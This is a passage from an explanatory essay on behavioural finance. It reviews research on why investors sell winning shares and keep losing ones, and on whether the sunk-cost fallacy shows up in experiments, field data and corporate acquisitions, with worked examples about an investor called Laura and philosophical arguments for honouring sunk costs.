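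More recent trading records show the same tendency. Chen and Ren (2026), in *Corporate Transparency and the Disposition Effect*, analysed 11,323 portfolios from 2016 to 2023 on Xueqiu, a Chinese website where investors can show one another their real trades. Most of the more than 14 million observations were days on which an investor held a share and did nothing. Investors sold in 3.4% of observations. Being in profit raised the probability of a sale by about 2.3 percentage points, after allowing for holding time, market conditions and the company's finances. That implies a chance of selling of about 4.8% for winners and 2.5% for losers.

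The disposition effect may be larger among investors who keep their trades private. Chen and Ren cite a European study in which it was about 35% smaller when other people could see an investor's trades, as they can on Xueqiu.

Chen and Ren also found a smaller disposition effect for companies that published better information. Investors in those companies mostly became more patient with winners, but they also held on to losers for longer, apparently because they regarded the loss as temporary. A smaller disposition effect therefore doesn't always mean that people are more willing to sell at a loss.

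### Why people keep losers

The curvature of prospect theory's value function seems to offer a simple explanation for why investors sell winners and hold losers. Suppose one of Laura's shareholdings is up £200, another is down £200, and each is equally likely to rise or fall by another £200. She can sell the winner and keep the £200 gain, or hold it and end up with either a £400 gain or nothing. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88, she values a £400 gain only 1.84 times as much as a £200 gain, so she values a half chance of it 0.92 times as much, and she sells. By the same calculation, an even chance of a £400 loss or no loss is 0.92 times as bad as a certain £200 loss, so she holds the loser.

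The effect in this example comes entirely from the curvature. Loss aversion plays no part, because λ multiplies both sides of the comparison for the loser and doesn't appear in the comparison for the winner.

When λ does matter, it can undermine the explanation. With a λ of 2.25 and the same exponent, Laura would have bought shares that might fall by £200 only if they had an equal chance of rising by more than about £500. If she still thinks each company offers odds like those, she should keep the winner as well as the loser. To address this problem, Nicholas Barberis and Wei Xiong developed models of *realisation utility*, in which investors feel a gain or loss only when they sell. An investor can then enjoy a gain by selling a winner and put off the pain of a loss by keeping a loser.

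If people disliked realising a loss in itself, they should be noticeably more willing to sell just above the purchase price than just below it. Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011), in *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?*, found little sign of such a jump. The probability of selling formed a V when plotted against profit. Investors were least likely to sell shares whose price had hardly moved, and among shares they had held for only a short time, they were much more likely to sell big losers than small ones. According to Chen and Ren's account of the study, the V is steeper on the side of gains, so investors still sold more winners on average. But an investor who couldn't bear to realise a loss would not be so quick to sell the worst losers. Large price moves may lead people to sell by changing their minds about a company or by attracting their attention.

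Investors may also keep losing investments because they expect them to recover. Ignatius (1999), summarising Odean's study for financial analysts, gives this as the main alternative to prospect theory. The later returns in Odean's study show that this belief was wrong on average, but investors could have held it sincerely.

In an experiment published in 1998, Martin Weber and Colin Camerer separated people's beliefs about a share's prospects from their reluctance to sell it. Some shares had a better chance of rising each period than others, and participants had to work out which from the prices. A share that had risen was therefore more likely to be a good one. People still tended to sell winners and keep losers, a pattern called the disposition effect. In another version, the computer sold everyone's shares at the end of each period, and participants could buy them back at the same price.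 Anyone who expected a loser to recover could have bought it back, but the disposition effect was much smaller. People were often unwilling to buy back losers they would otherwise have kept, which suggests that many of those who kept losers had a reason other than the shares' prospects.

Believing that an investment will recover and being reluctant to sell it can also reinforce each other. Chen and Ren describe a 2024 experiment by Bachmann in which some people chose how much of a risky asset to hold and others had no choice. After a loss, those who had chosen were more optimistic about the asset and held it longer than those who hadn't, though both groups faced the same risk. If Laura says her shares are bound to recover, she may believe it partly because she picked them.

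### Regret over buying, selling and missing the peak

That experiment also points towards regret, since people regret their decisions rather than bad luck. Shefrin and Statman suggested that an investor who sells at a loss has to admit that buying was a mistake, while one who sells at a gain can take pride in having chosen well. As long as she keeps a losing investment, it might still prove a good choice.

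*The Effect of Anticipated and Experienced Regret and Pride on Investors’ Future Selling Decisions* (Lee, Kräussl and Paas, 2012) cites evidence from Barbara Summers and Darren Duxbury that people show the disposition effect only when they feel responsible for the investment. This is difficult to explain with prospect theory, which treats a £200 loss the same whoever chose the shares.

Lee and colleagues then measured the emotions directly. In their first experiment, 66 Dutch students held a share whose price fell for up to ten periods, and their pay depended on what they had left. Students who expected to feel less regret were more likely to sell. In a similar experiment with a rising share, those who expected to feel more pride were more likely to sell. Regret that a person already feels may work differently from regret she expects. Lee and colleagues predicted that it would encourage people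 to sell, just as regretful customers switch to another firm, and they report that past regret and pride also affected selling. They had not expected regret to matter for rising shares or pride for falling ones, but both did.

Investors can also regret having missed a better price. Laura's shares were worth £1,300 in the summer and fell past £1,100 in the autumn. At £1,100 she was still £100 ahead of what she had paid. If her reference point was the purchase price, then according to prospect theory she would have been inclined to sell and take the gain. If it was the £1,300 she could have had in the summer, selling at £1,100 would have felt like losing £200.

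In an article for VoxEU, Paul Viefers and Philipp Strack describe an experiment on this kind of regret. Participants watched a share price move and decided when to sell, over many rounds. Under either expected utility theory or prospect theory with a fixed reference point, each person would have a minimum selling price and sell whenever the share reached it. Instead, participants' selling prices varied a lot from round to round, and they were reluctant to sell much below the highest price they had seen. Viefers and Strack estimate that this led participants to hold out for prices up to 24% higher than they had originally planned.

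Investors can also regret a sale because of what the price does afterwards. In the stock market experiment in *Dynamic Regret Avoidance* (Fioretti, Vostroknutov and Coricelli, 2022), participants knew in advance whether they would still see the price after selling. Those who wouldn't see it were influenced only by regret about high prices they had already missed. Those who would see it also tried to avoid regret about selling just before a rise. As price movements changed the balance between the two regrets, these participants switched from avoiding one to avoiding the other.

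A real investor can nearly always look up the price of a share she has sold, so Laura is in the second group. At £800, she may hold on because she missed the chance to sell at £1,300 and because she can imagine selling today and seeing £1,000 in March. The same feelings can affect whether she ever buys the shares again.

*Buying the same stock -- again* (2011) summarises research by Michal Strahilevitz, Odean and Brad Barber, who examined more than 700,000 share purchases. Investors were between one-half and two-thirds more likely to buy back shares they had sold at a gain than shares they had sold at a loss. They were similarly more likely to buy back shares that had fallen since they sold them than shares that had risen, and to buy more of a share they already owned if it had fallen.

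The researchers argue that investors avoid purchases that would remind them of a mistake. If Laura sold at £800 and the shares rose to £900, buying them back would cost her £100 more than she had sold them for. If they fell to £700, she could be pleased she had sold. But investors who believe that falling shares are bargains would also buy after a fall, even if they felt no regret. That belief doesn't easily explain why investors avoided shares they had sold at a loss, though they may have decided they were bad at judging those companies.

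A 2016 experiment by Cary Frydman and Camerer makes the bargain-hunting explanation less likely. They recorded the brain activity of people trading in an artificial market where shares that had recently risen would probably keep rising, so participants had no good reason to wait for a lower price. Participants were still unwilling to buy back shares that had recently risen, although doing so would have earned them more. When a share that someone had decided not to buy went up, the researchers detected what they interpret as a regret signal in a part of the brain involved in processing rewards. People with stronger signals made the buying-back mistake more often, and those who made it often also tended to have a large disposition effect. The correlation between the signal and the mistake doesn't show that one caused the other, and that part of the brain also responds to much besides regret.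 Even so, the results fit well with the trading records.

### Paper losses and realised losses

Whether people sell can also affect how much risk they take next. Some researchers had found that people gamble more after a loss, and others that they gamble less. In 2016 the economist Alex Imas showed that both can be right. Participants made a series of bets on a lottery that was profitable on average but usually lost. Before the last bet, some of those who had lost had to hand over the money, while others only saw how much they were down. Those who had handed over the money then bet less, while those with the same loss on paper bet more.

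Imas argues that handing over the money closes the mental account. While the account is open, a person can hope to win back what she has lost by making a bigger bet. Once she has paid, she sees the next bet as a new risk of losing.

This matters more for Laura than the £27. An investor who merely keeps a loser earns slightly less on average. One who buys more of it to get back to £1,000 sooner can lose a lot more, particularly if she would never have put so much money into one company to begin with. (The effect of past spending on projects involves similar behaviour, but there a person usually has to keep paying in order to continue.)

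### When it makes sense to hold

This doesn't mean Laura should sell every share that falls. A useful test is whether she would buy the shares today for £800 if she didn't own them. Weber and Camerer's participants in effect faced that question every period when the computer sold their shares automatically and they could buy them back.

Taxes and trading costs can affect whether it makes sense to sell. In many countries, investors pay tax on a gain only when they sell, so delaying the bill is often a good reason to keep a winner. Selling a loser can reduce the tax on other gains, so tax is rarely a good reason to keep one.

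Trading costs can be a reason to keep a winner or a loser. Suppose it costs Laura 1% to sell her shares and another 1% to buy the index fund, about £16 altogether. The losing shares in Odean's study lagged behind the market by about 1.1 percentage points over the following year, or about £9 on £800. On that evidence alone, switching would cost her more than she could expect to gain in the first year. The disposition effect is most clearly a mistake when she has to sell something anyway and chooses a share because it is worth more than she paid for it.

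If the price has fallen because the whole market has, she has learned little about the company, but if the company has lost its largest customer, she has reason to reconsider holding the stock. A stock that has risen can also come to make up a dangerously large part of her savings, and selling some of it then reduces her risk, whatever she paid for it.

### Automatic selling rules

Viefers and Strack suggest that investors decide in advance how large a loss they will accept, though they didn't test this. An investor can do this with a *stop-loss order*, an instruction to her broker to sell if the shares fall to a chosen price below the current one. With a *take-gain order*, the broker sells if the shares rise to a chosen price above the current one.

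Urs Fischbacher, Gerson Hoffmann and Simeon Schudy tested both kinds of order in a laboratory experiment published in 2017. Participants who could set automatic orders had a smaller disposition effect than those who had to make every sale themselves, mainly because they realised more of their losses. The orders probably helped because people set them before they had any losses. Weber and Camerer's forced sales worked even though participants could undo them immediately, so it may be enough that investors don't have to make the sale themselves.

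But a smaller disposition effect doesn't guarantee more money. In Weber and Camerer's market, a fall was evidence that a share was a bad one, so selling after a fall was usually right. If past prices don't help predict future ones, a stop-loss order limits how much an investor can lose on one share, but it won't raise her average return, and she pays trading costs each time it triggers a sale. In a sudden crash, the price may drop past her limit, so she gets less than she planned.

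A stop-loss order at £900 would have sold Laura's shares for about £900 instead of £800. But if the shares had dipped to £890 in the spring before climbing to £1,300, the same order would have sold them before the rise, and she could have spent the summer watching the gains she had missed.

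## Continuing or stopping after money has been spent: the evidence

The rule about ignoring sunk costs applies to projects as well as shares. Suppose a firm has spent £80,000 on new software and needs another £20,000 to finish it. Nobody would buy it half-finished. If the finished software will earn £15,000, the firm should stop, because finishing would lose another £5,000. If it will earn £25,000, the firm should finish, even though the project as a whole will lose money.

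| | Software earns £15,000 | Software earns £25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | −£80,000 | −£80,000 |
| Finish | −£85,000 | −£75,000 |

The £80,000 is part of all four totals, so it can't affect which choice is better. A manager breaks the rule if she finishes the £15,000 project so that the £80,000 won't have been for nothing, or if she abandons the £25,000 project because it has already lost so much.

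If a rival offered £10,000 for the unfinished software, only £70,000 would be sunk. The firm should then sell in either case, because finishing would gain it at most £5,000. (The rule assumes that the earnings include everything the firm cares about, such as its reputation for finishing what it starts.)

### Questionnaires and theatre tickets

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw published an experiment in which 240 business students played the part of a finance executive. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, while others learned that a previous executive had chosen. They then read that the funded division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other groups gave the funded division between $8 million and $10 million on average.

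Staw's experiment tested the effect of responsibility for a failure, not of the amount spent, which was $10 million for everyone. Students may also have thought that a struggling division needed the money more, though that doesn't explain why responsibility mattered. Attempts to repeat the result have had limited success. The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's database of replications lists one failure from 2021 and one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), for which the researchers registered their plans in advance, reports partial support.

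Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, varied whether money had already been spent. They asked some students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into a plane that radar couldn't detect. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) would have spent the last 10% of the research money to finish the plane. Other students read that nothing had been spent and that an employee was proposing to build such a plane for $1 million. Of these 60 students, 10 (17%) agreed, and the result was exactly the same when the proposed plane cost $10 million.

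The difference is large, but the decisions were hypothetical, and the students didn't know how much a finished plane would earn. Under the standard rule, continuing is a mistake only if that amount is less than the remaining cost. A plane that is 90% complete may also seem more likely to work than one that exists only as an employee's suggestion. Arkes and Blumer accept that their more complicated stories allow other explanations.

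They thought the answers to a simpler question about skiing were harder to explain without sunk costs. Students imagined buying a $100 trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, then discovering that both were on the same weekend. Although they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, 33 of 61 chose Michigan. But when other students imagined winning a free trip to either place, 44 of 86 chose the one worth $100. They had paid nothing, so sunk costs can't explain their choice. Perhaps the higher price made the trip seem better.

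In the theatre experiment, Arkes and Blumer sold real season tickets to the first 60 buyers at a university box office, charging each $15, $13 or $8 at random. They left out six people who had bought tickets as couples and counted how many tickets the other 54 used.

| Price paid | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
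| $8 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

Buyers had already decided to come before they learned the price, so the people who paid more weren't simply keener on theatre. But if the amount spent matters, a $7 discount should have reduced attendance much more than a $2 discount, and attendance was almost the same with either. The evidence is also statistically weak, because Arkes and Blumer used one-sided tests. With the usual two-sided tests, neither discount's effect would have been significant, even in the first half of the season.

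### Experiments with real stakes

*Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, a recent preprint, describes the sunk-cost effect as well documented in surveys, but the evidence from behaviour as limited and inconsistent. A 2015 meta-analysis by Stefan Roth, Thomas Robbert and Lennart Straus usefully separated decisions about using something already bought, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about finishing a project. However, many sunk-cost studies ask hypothetical questions, and combining their results doesn't show what people do with their own money.

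Daniel Friedman and colleagues looked for the sunk cost effect in a computer game in 2007. Players dug for treasure on an island and could pay to move to another, at a cost that turned out to be high or low. A player who cared about sunk costs would have stayed longer on an island that had cost more to reach. Across many versions of the game, the effect was small and inconsistent.

Another experiment found the opposite of the usual effect. *Still in Search of the Sunk Cost Bias* (Wibral, Riedl and Negrini, 2020) describes a two-stage investment in which the experimenters set the size of the first investment and whether the participant was responsible for it. Participants then decided whether to continue. The later version, *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022), reports that people were less likely to continue after a larger initial investment. When the researchers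 used hypothetical scenarios, they found the usual effect. This contrast is a good reason to be wary of the radar-plane result, since people may predict their own behaviour badly.

The largest of these experiments found the usual effect, but it was small. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, had 1,806 Americans earn money in a memory game and then buy a ticket to a second game, which paid them for counting zeros. The ticket cost $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50, chosen at random after they had agreed to buy it. They knew all three possible prices beforehand, so they had no reason to take a high price as a sign of a better game. Theatregoers who paid full price had no such information and might have inferred that the plays were better.

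People could stop counting whenever they liked. The overall average was 13.7 minutes, and those who had paid $2.50 played for 1.1 minutes longer than those who had paid $0.50. The difference was 0.09 standard deviations and narrowly missed significance on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.054). It was significant when the researchers left out people who had misremembered the price or the average bonus. There is probably some effect, but most earlier experiments were far too small to detect it.

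The same researchers ran a field experiment on YouTube, where the sunk cost was time. A browser extension made 410 users wait 0, 5 or 10 seconds before they could skip an advertisement. Over 11,328 videos, longer waits had no significant overall effect on viewing time. The share of people who left before the video started was 5.2 percentage points higher with the 10-second wait than with none. The wait wasn't yet a sunk cost for those people, because they could still avoid the rest of it by leaving.

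Field experiments with random discounts have also had mixed results. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues list studies that found no effect of price on the use of water treatment in Zambia, mosquito nets in Kenya or extra tutorials for students. In Ecuador, however, attendance was higher at schools where pupils had to pay for their uniforms. Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on mental effort as mixed.

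### Separating the cost from the person who paid it

Most people choose how much to spend, which makes field evidence hard to interpret. Basketball teams, for example, give more playing time to players they picked early in the draft, even when the players' performance doesn't seem to justify it. This could be a sunk-cost effect, since early picks are costly, but teams also use those picks on the players they think are best, and may reasonably take a while to change their minds. To isolate the effect of cost, researchers need it to vary for reasons unrelated to how much the buyer wants something or what she knows about it.

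*The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* (Augenblick, 2016) uses records from Swoopo, a website where each bid cost a nonrefundable 75 cents. Each bid extended the auction slightly, and the last bidder won the right to buy the item at a low price. Someone who has already spent $30 on bids has no better chance of winning with the next one than someone who has just arrived. In theory, each bid should return 75 cents on average, but bids late in an auction returned only 18 to 24 cents.

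People became less willing to leave an auction as their spending rose. A love of gambling or of winning could explain why they bid too much, but it doesn't by itself explain this pattern. Keen bidders spend more and stay longer, so Augenblick used 13 million bids to compare each of 129,000 users with themselves in other auctions. When a person's spending in an auction doubled, the chance of leaving after the next bid fell by 1.9 percentage points. Without this comparison, the estimated fall would have been about 3.1 points, so more than a third of the apparent effect came from differences between people.

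Augenblick admits that the comparison doesn't rule out every form of selection. For example, someone who badly wants a camera on Monday but doesn't care about it on Friday will both spend more and stay longer on Monday. But bidders' recent spending in other auctions had at most about 5% as much effect as their spending in the current one, so a general mood for bidding can't be the whole explanation. Gonçalves and Fonseca (2016), in *Learning through simultaneous play*, also found that bidders were less likely to drop out of a penny auction after placing more bids. The effect faded among Augenblick's most experienced bidders.

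Anyone registering a new car in Singapore must pay a registration tax and buy a government certificate, whose price is set at auction twice a month. An owner who gives up the car early gets part of both back, but 20% of the certificate price and 25% of the tax are lost as soon as the car is registered. Ho, Png and Reza studied 8,264 cars of one brand in *Sunk Cost Fallacy in Driving the World's Costliest Cars* (2017). The immediate loss on these cars averaged about S$17,000.

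Ho and colleagues estimate that a 10% higher sunk cost leads to about 0.5% more driving. Between 2009 and 2013 the average sunk cost more than doubled, which by their estimate added 86 kilometres a month, or 5.6%. When cars become more expensive, the only people who buy them may be those who plan to drive a lot, so they looked at how each car's monthly distance changed over time, which removes any constant difference between heavy and light drivers. Driving fell faster with age in cars with a higher sunk cost, as they expected if owners gradually stop thinking about what they paid.

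This method can't remove differences in how people's driving changes over time. For example, someone who buys at a very high price may have an unusual short-term need for a car, and would then cut back sooner. Ho and colleagues tested and rejected that explanation and two similar ones, but their main result still depends on a detailed model of driving. In simpler regressions, the link between sunk costs and average driving was uncertain, and the part of the sunk cost that came from the tax showed no clear link.

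**Company acquisitions.** Guenzel's *In Too Deep* (2025) has the best method of the three because it studies acquisitions whose cost changed after the buyer had committed itself. Some companies pay for an acquisition with a fixed number of their own shares. Suppose a buyer promises a million shares worth £50 each, and a rise in the whole stock market takes them to £55 before the deal closes. The acquisition now costs £55 million instead of £50 million, although neither the buyer's decision nor the business it is buying has changed.

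Guenzel compared 279 such acquisitions that the buyer later sold with similar ones it kept. He used only the part of each cost change that came from the stock market as a whole, since a rise in the buyer's own shares might reflect good news about the deal. An increase in this part from the 25th to the 75th percentile, about 1.3% of the buyer's market value, lowered the rate at which buyers later sold the business by 8% to 9%.

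Selection could still explain Guenzel's result if buyers pulled out of doubtful deals when the cost rose, leaving only the good ones. But buyers rarely withdrew after the market had risen, and removing the deals most likely to collapse didn't change the result. A rising market might also have made managers more optimistic about what they had bought, but market movements just after completion, which couldn't affect the price, had no effect on whether they later sold it. Movements before completion also had no effect when the contract fixed the price in dollars, although only about 90 of those deals could be tested.

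A buyer in a fixed-share deal gives up the same fraction of itself whatever happens to the market, so a market rise may not make the deal more expensive. If it doesn't, managers are responding to a dollar figure that has even less bearing on their decision than an ordinary sunk cost. The study doesn't establish how much money firms lose by holding on to businesses, since that would require knowing what each one would have sold for and earned.

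### Why past spending might matter

Thaler's explanation is that people keep a mental account open until they finish or give up. Arkes and Blumer adapt his example of two friends with tickets to a football game during a blizzard. The friend who won his ticket stays home, but the one who paid $12 wants to go. Because he is already down $12, under prospect theory enduring the storm adds less to his sense of loss than it would if he had lost nothing.

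The same reasoning can lead a manager to gamble on the software project. Suppose another £20,000 would buy an even chance of earning £40,000 or nothing. If she treats this as a new project, she has an even chance of gaining or losing £20,000, and she refuses it if her λ is above 1. If she adds it to an account that is £80,000 down, she must choose between a certain loss of £80,000 and an even chance of losing £60,000 or £100,000. λ then doesn't affect her choice, as with Laura's losing shares. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88 and amounts in thousands, the certain loss has a weight of 47.3 and the gamble 47.1, so she continues.

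But she only just prefers to continue. She would stop if the possible earnings were below about £39,400, so curvature alone makes her accept an expected loss of only up to about £300. Adding the 1992 decision weights raises this limit to about £1,900. Neither curvature nor the weights can explain why anyone would pay £20,000 for a certain £15,000, because doing so increases a loss of £80,000 to £85,000.

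Loss aversion matters more when people continue by putting in effort instead of money. A player who paid $2.50 for the counting game may feel that she is losing until she has earned it back, and loss aversion gives her an extra reason to keep counting. If so, raising the price should lengthen play mainly when it turns a comfortable gain into a loss. Play instead rose by about half a minute for each extra dollar, with no sign of the predicted jump, but the effect of price was so small that the experiment could easily have missed a jump.

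Arkes and Blumer prefer a different explanation, that people don't want to appear wasteful. They asked students to imagine owning two identical frozen dinners, bought for $3 and $5, with room to eat only one. The total cost is $8 either way. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 one. In another question, a printing company could buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. Of students told that the company had just bought new delivery trucks, 77% would buy the press, compared with 53% of those told that it had just bought a new press of its own. Here past spending made people less willing to spend more, apparently because buying the second press would make the first look like a waste.

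In self-justification, the manager continues the project to avoid admitting a mistake. Shefrin and Statman suggested the same motive for investors who hold on to stocks that have fallen. Psychologists often explain this with *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs or actions conflict. People can reduce it by persuading themselves that the project is good after all. Students who read that the company had already spent $10 million gave the plane a 41% chance of financial success on average, compared with 34% for those who read that it had spent nothing. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether this optimism caused the decision to continue or resulted from it.

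Regret is a closely related motive, but it doesn't require her to deceive herself. She may know that starting was a mistake and continue because success would spare her the regret. The friend with the $12 ticket may likewise go to the game because he expects to regret wasting the money if he stays home.

### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations overlap, and they all predict that a manager who chose a failing project herself will continue it. Researchers could tell them apart by changing one feature of the decision at a time. The table shows how each explanation predicts the sunk-cost effect would change.

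| Change | Open account | Waste | Self-justification | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else decided to start | No change | No change | Weaker | Weaker |
| A charity can use the unfinished work | No change | Weaker | No change | No change |
| The manager has accepted the loss and closed the account | Weaker | No change | No change | No change |
| Bad luck raised the cost, not bad judgement | No change | No change | Weaker | No change |

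Researchers have studied responsibility more than any other feature. Arkes and Blumer repeated the radar-plane question about an airline company the student wasn't running, and 64% would have finished the plane, compared with 85% when the student was president. They took this as a sign that personal involvement strengthens the effect. But approval also fell when no money had been spent yet, from 17% to 5%. The gap caused by past spending therefore fell only from 69 percentage points to 58 when students had no decision of their own to defend.

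Responsibility plays a larger role in Guenzel's study of acquisitions. Among businesses that the buyer eventually sold, the same increase in cost lowered the rate of sale by 13% while the chief executive who made the deal was still in charge, and by 7% under a successor, a figure barely distinguishable from zero. Guenzel found no stronger effect among younger chief executives, who have more of their careers left to protect. This is some evidence against the explanation that chief executives hold on because their boards would blame them for selling at a loss.

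Researchers have studied luck less, but chance determined both Guenzel's cost changes and the ticket prices in the counting game, and both still seemed to affect behaviour. Self-justification doesn't easily explain this, since nobody needs to defend a rise in the stock market or an unlucky draw. Regret explains it better, because an unlucky price can still make a person wish she hadn't bought the ticket.

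Martens and Orzen concluded from a 2021 laboratory study, cited by Guenzel, that prospect theory and self-justification together best explained their results. A combination is plausible, but it also has to explain the reverse effect. Negrini and colleagues suggest that loss aversion could have made their participants stop after a large investment, whereas under the open-account explanation it should make people keep going. The effect of loss aversion may depend on whether people add the next loss to the old one or treat it as new. An experiment would have to measure that separately before it could test either prediction.

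## When past spending can be a good reason to continue

Someone who continues a project after spending a lot on it may still be following the standard rule of ignoring sunk costs. Past spending often comes with good reasons to continue, such as having little left to pay. Some philosophers go further and claim that past spending can be a reason in itself.

Under the test in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* (Doody, 2020), a person honours sunk costs if she continues but would have stopped if everything else had been the same and she had not spent the money.

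### Reasons that come with the spending

Suppose a project costs £10,000 in total and then has a 50% chance of producing something worth £12,000. The result is worth £6,000 on average, so starting is a mistake. But someone who has already spent £9,000 on it can get the same 50% chance for another £1,000, so she should continue.

| Already spent | Still to pay | Average value of the result | Average gain from continuing |
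|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £10,000 | £6,000 | −£4,000 |
| £2,000 | £8,000 | £6,000 | −£2,000 |
| £4,000 | £6,000 | £6,000 | £0 |
| £9,000 | £1,000 | £6,000 | +£5,000 |

This follows the standard rule, because the calculation uses only the remaining cost and the possible prize. The last £1,000 would be just as worthwhile if a stranger had paid the £9,000. But an observer who saw people stop after £2,000 and continue after £9,000 might well mistake this for a sunk-cost effect. Gwern's *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a sceptical online review, lists several experiments in which being close to completion influenced people more than the amount they had spent.

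This reasoning depends on an accurate estimate of what is left to pay. If each "last" £1,000 leads to another, she can make seven payments that each look worthwhile and still spend more in total than the result is worth on average. Each overrun should make her raise her estimate of the remaining cost.

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that it is often rational to let past spending affect a choice, because that spending provides information and affects reputation, and because money and time are limited. In an earlier version that Gwern quotes, they point out that past spending is uninformative only if the chance of succeeding at the next attempt never changes. For example, someone who pays £1 a roll until a die shows a six always has a one in six chance, however much she has already spent.

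Failed attempts usually change the chance that the next one will succeed, but they can either raise or lower it. Someone searching ten boxes for a prize has a one-in-ten chance with the first box and, after eight empty boxes, a one-in-two chance with the ninth. An oil company might think that a field has a 50% chance of containing oil, and that each well has a 50% chance of finding it if it's there. The first well then has a one-in-four chance of success, but the chance falls to one in six after one dry well and one in ten after two. In both cases the evidence comes from the failed attempts, not from their cost. The company would learn just as much from dry wells that a rival had paid for.

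Laura's shares are more like the die. Losing £200 doesn't bring a recovery any closer, and other investors can see the same price history. *The Sunk Costs Fallacy or Argument from Waste* (Walton, 2002) gives an example in which past work is more informative. A graduate student has spent five years on a PhD and wonders whether to leave for law school. If he has written most of the thesis, he has less left to do than a new student and knows much more about whether he can do it. If he has spent three of those years getting nowhere, they are more like dry wells and give him reason to doubt that he will finish.

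Past spending can also remove alternatives. A firm that had £100,000 and has spent £80,000 on software can't switch to a better project that costs £50,000, so finishing the software may be the best option it can afford. Years spent in a career can have the same effect, because a person with fewer working years left has less time to recover the cost of training for a new one. Laura doesn't have this reason to hold on, because she can sell and put the whole £800 into the index fund.

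Finishing a project can also help a firm's reputation. If customers trust a firm that finishes what it starts, completing software that loses another £5,000 could bring in enough business later to be worthwhile. *Sunk Costs* (Brian Weatherson, 2004) compares this to winning a game of Chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, which can work but becomes a terrible strategy if circumstances change slightly.

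Continuing a project can also protect a manager's reputation at the owners' expense. If finishing costs the owners £5,000 but saves the manager's £10,000 bonus, continuing is good for her but bad for them. Walton describes the same conflict in politics, where opponents can accuse anyone who cancels a project of having wasted public money. One senator defended a public works programme by arguing that stopping would waste the $1.1 billion already spent. He may have been acting rationally to protect himself, but that doesn't make continuing a good use of taxpayers' money.

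Past spending might also substitute for memory. In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely (2011) consider an investor who has forgotten her original forecast for a project. If she would have accepted a high cost only for a very promising project, having spent a lot is evidence that she once thought highly of it. That inference is reasonable, but she wouldn't need it if she had written the forecast down, and an old forecast may be out of date anyway.

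Finally, Gwern suggests that sticking with old projects may offset people's excessive optimism about new ones. Suppose finishing the current project would bring in £20,000 and a new idea looks worth £25,000 for the same further cost. If new ideas usually look 30% better than they turn out to be, the new one is worth about £19,000, and switching is a mistake. People who always switch also never learn what a finished project is worth. But a commenter on *Is sunk cost fallacy a fallacy*, a LessWrong discussion of Gwern's review, points out that learning can't explain Thaler's football ticket, because a fan who paid for his seat learns no more from sitting through a blizzard than one who got it free.

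### Self-control and commitment

Robert Nozick defended honouring sunk costs in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). In an example that Walton quotes, someone wants to go to more concerts but knows that she often won't feel like going out on the night. She buys tickets in advance instead of at the door because she hates wasting money and will go more often if she has already paid.

The argument assumes that she judges better in advance than on the night, that her dislike of waste is strong enough to get her out of the house, and that she gains more from the extra concerts than she loses on unused tickets. Suppose each ticket costs £20 and each concert is worth £30 to her. If she buys at the door, she goes three times and comes out £30 ahead. If she buys ten tickets in advance and uses eight, she comes out £40 ahead despite wasting two. If she uses only seven, she comes out £10 ahead and would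 have done better buying at the door.

The Prindle Institute (2022) adds that buying a ticket can convince a doubtful friend that the buyer will turn up, if the friend knows she honours sunk costs. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) gives another version of Nozick's argument, in which people who know they will follow through may be more careful about what they take on.

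Nozick also thought that actions have symbolic value, meaning that they can matter for what they stand for as well as for what they cause. Going to the concert might stand for being someone who keeps her resolutions. This argument is harder to assess, because almost any action can stand for something admirable. Leaving a bad concert at the interval, for example, could stand for not being bound by past mistakes.

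The self-control argument depends on a future benefit, which is more or less why the philosopher David Steele rejected it in 1996. In Doody's terms, Nozick gives a reason to *have* the tendency to honour sunk costs, which differs from a reason to go on a particular evening. Nozick's defender can reply that tickets will stop getting their holder to go if she makes an exception whenever she would rather stay in. That may be true when she is just being lazy, but staying home with a fever is unlikely to weaken the habit.

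Walton also defends some persistence as *precommitment*, in which people deliberately limit their later choices because they expect to benefit. For example, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't follow the Sirens, and a legislature passes laws that limit what it can do later. Walton proposes judging arguments from waste by a person's goals and commitments instead of by costs and benefits alone. His argument holds only if the person really did commit herself, had good reason to, and the goal is still worth pursuing.

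Spending money often doesn't involve a commitment of this kind. Doody contrasts two people who buy opera tickets. One wants to become an opera lover and buys a ticket to make herself go whether she feels like it or not. The other buys a ticket so that she can go if she feels like it. If the second person stays home, she hasn't broken any commitment.

Laura's purchase was of the second kind. She bought the shares because she expected them to do well, not to make herself keep them whatever happened. An investor who tends to panic may benefit from a rule against selling in a crash, but the rule works equally well whether she has gained or lost on her purchase. Precommitment is more useful to the PhD student if he foresaw that the final year would be tedious and arranged his life to get through it. But if he has since learned that he doesn't want an academic career, his earlier judgement is no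 longer a good reason to continue.

### Making past efforts count

Thomas Kelly argued in 2004 that people can reasonably act for the sake of the past. In the passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, he says a person may want the sacrifices others made for a worthwhile goal to help achieve it. Sometimes that depends on her, because she can finish a project that the people who started it no longer can. Kelly says that finishing it *redeems* their efforts, which gives her a reason to do so.

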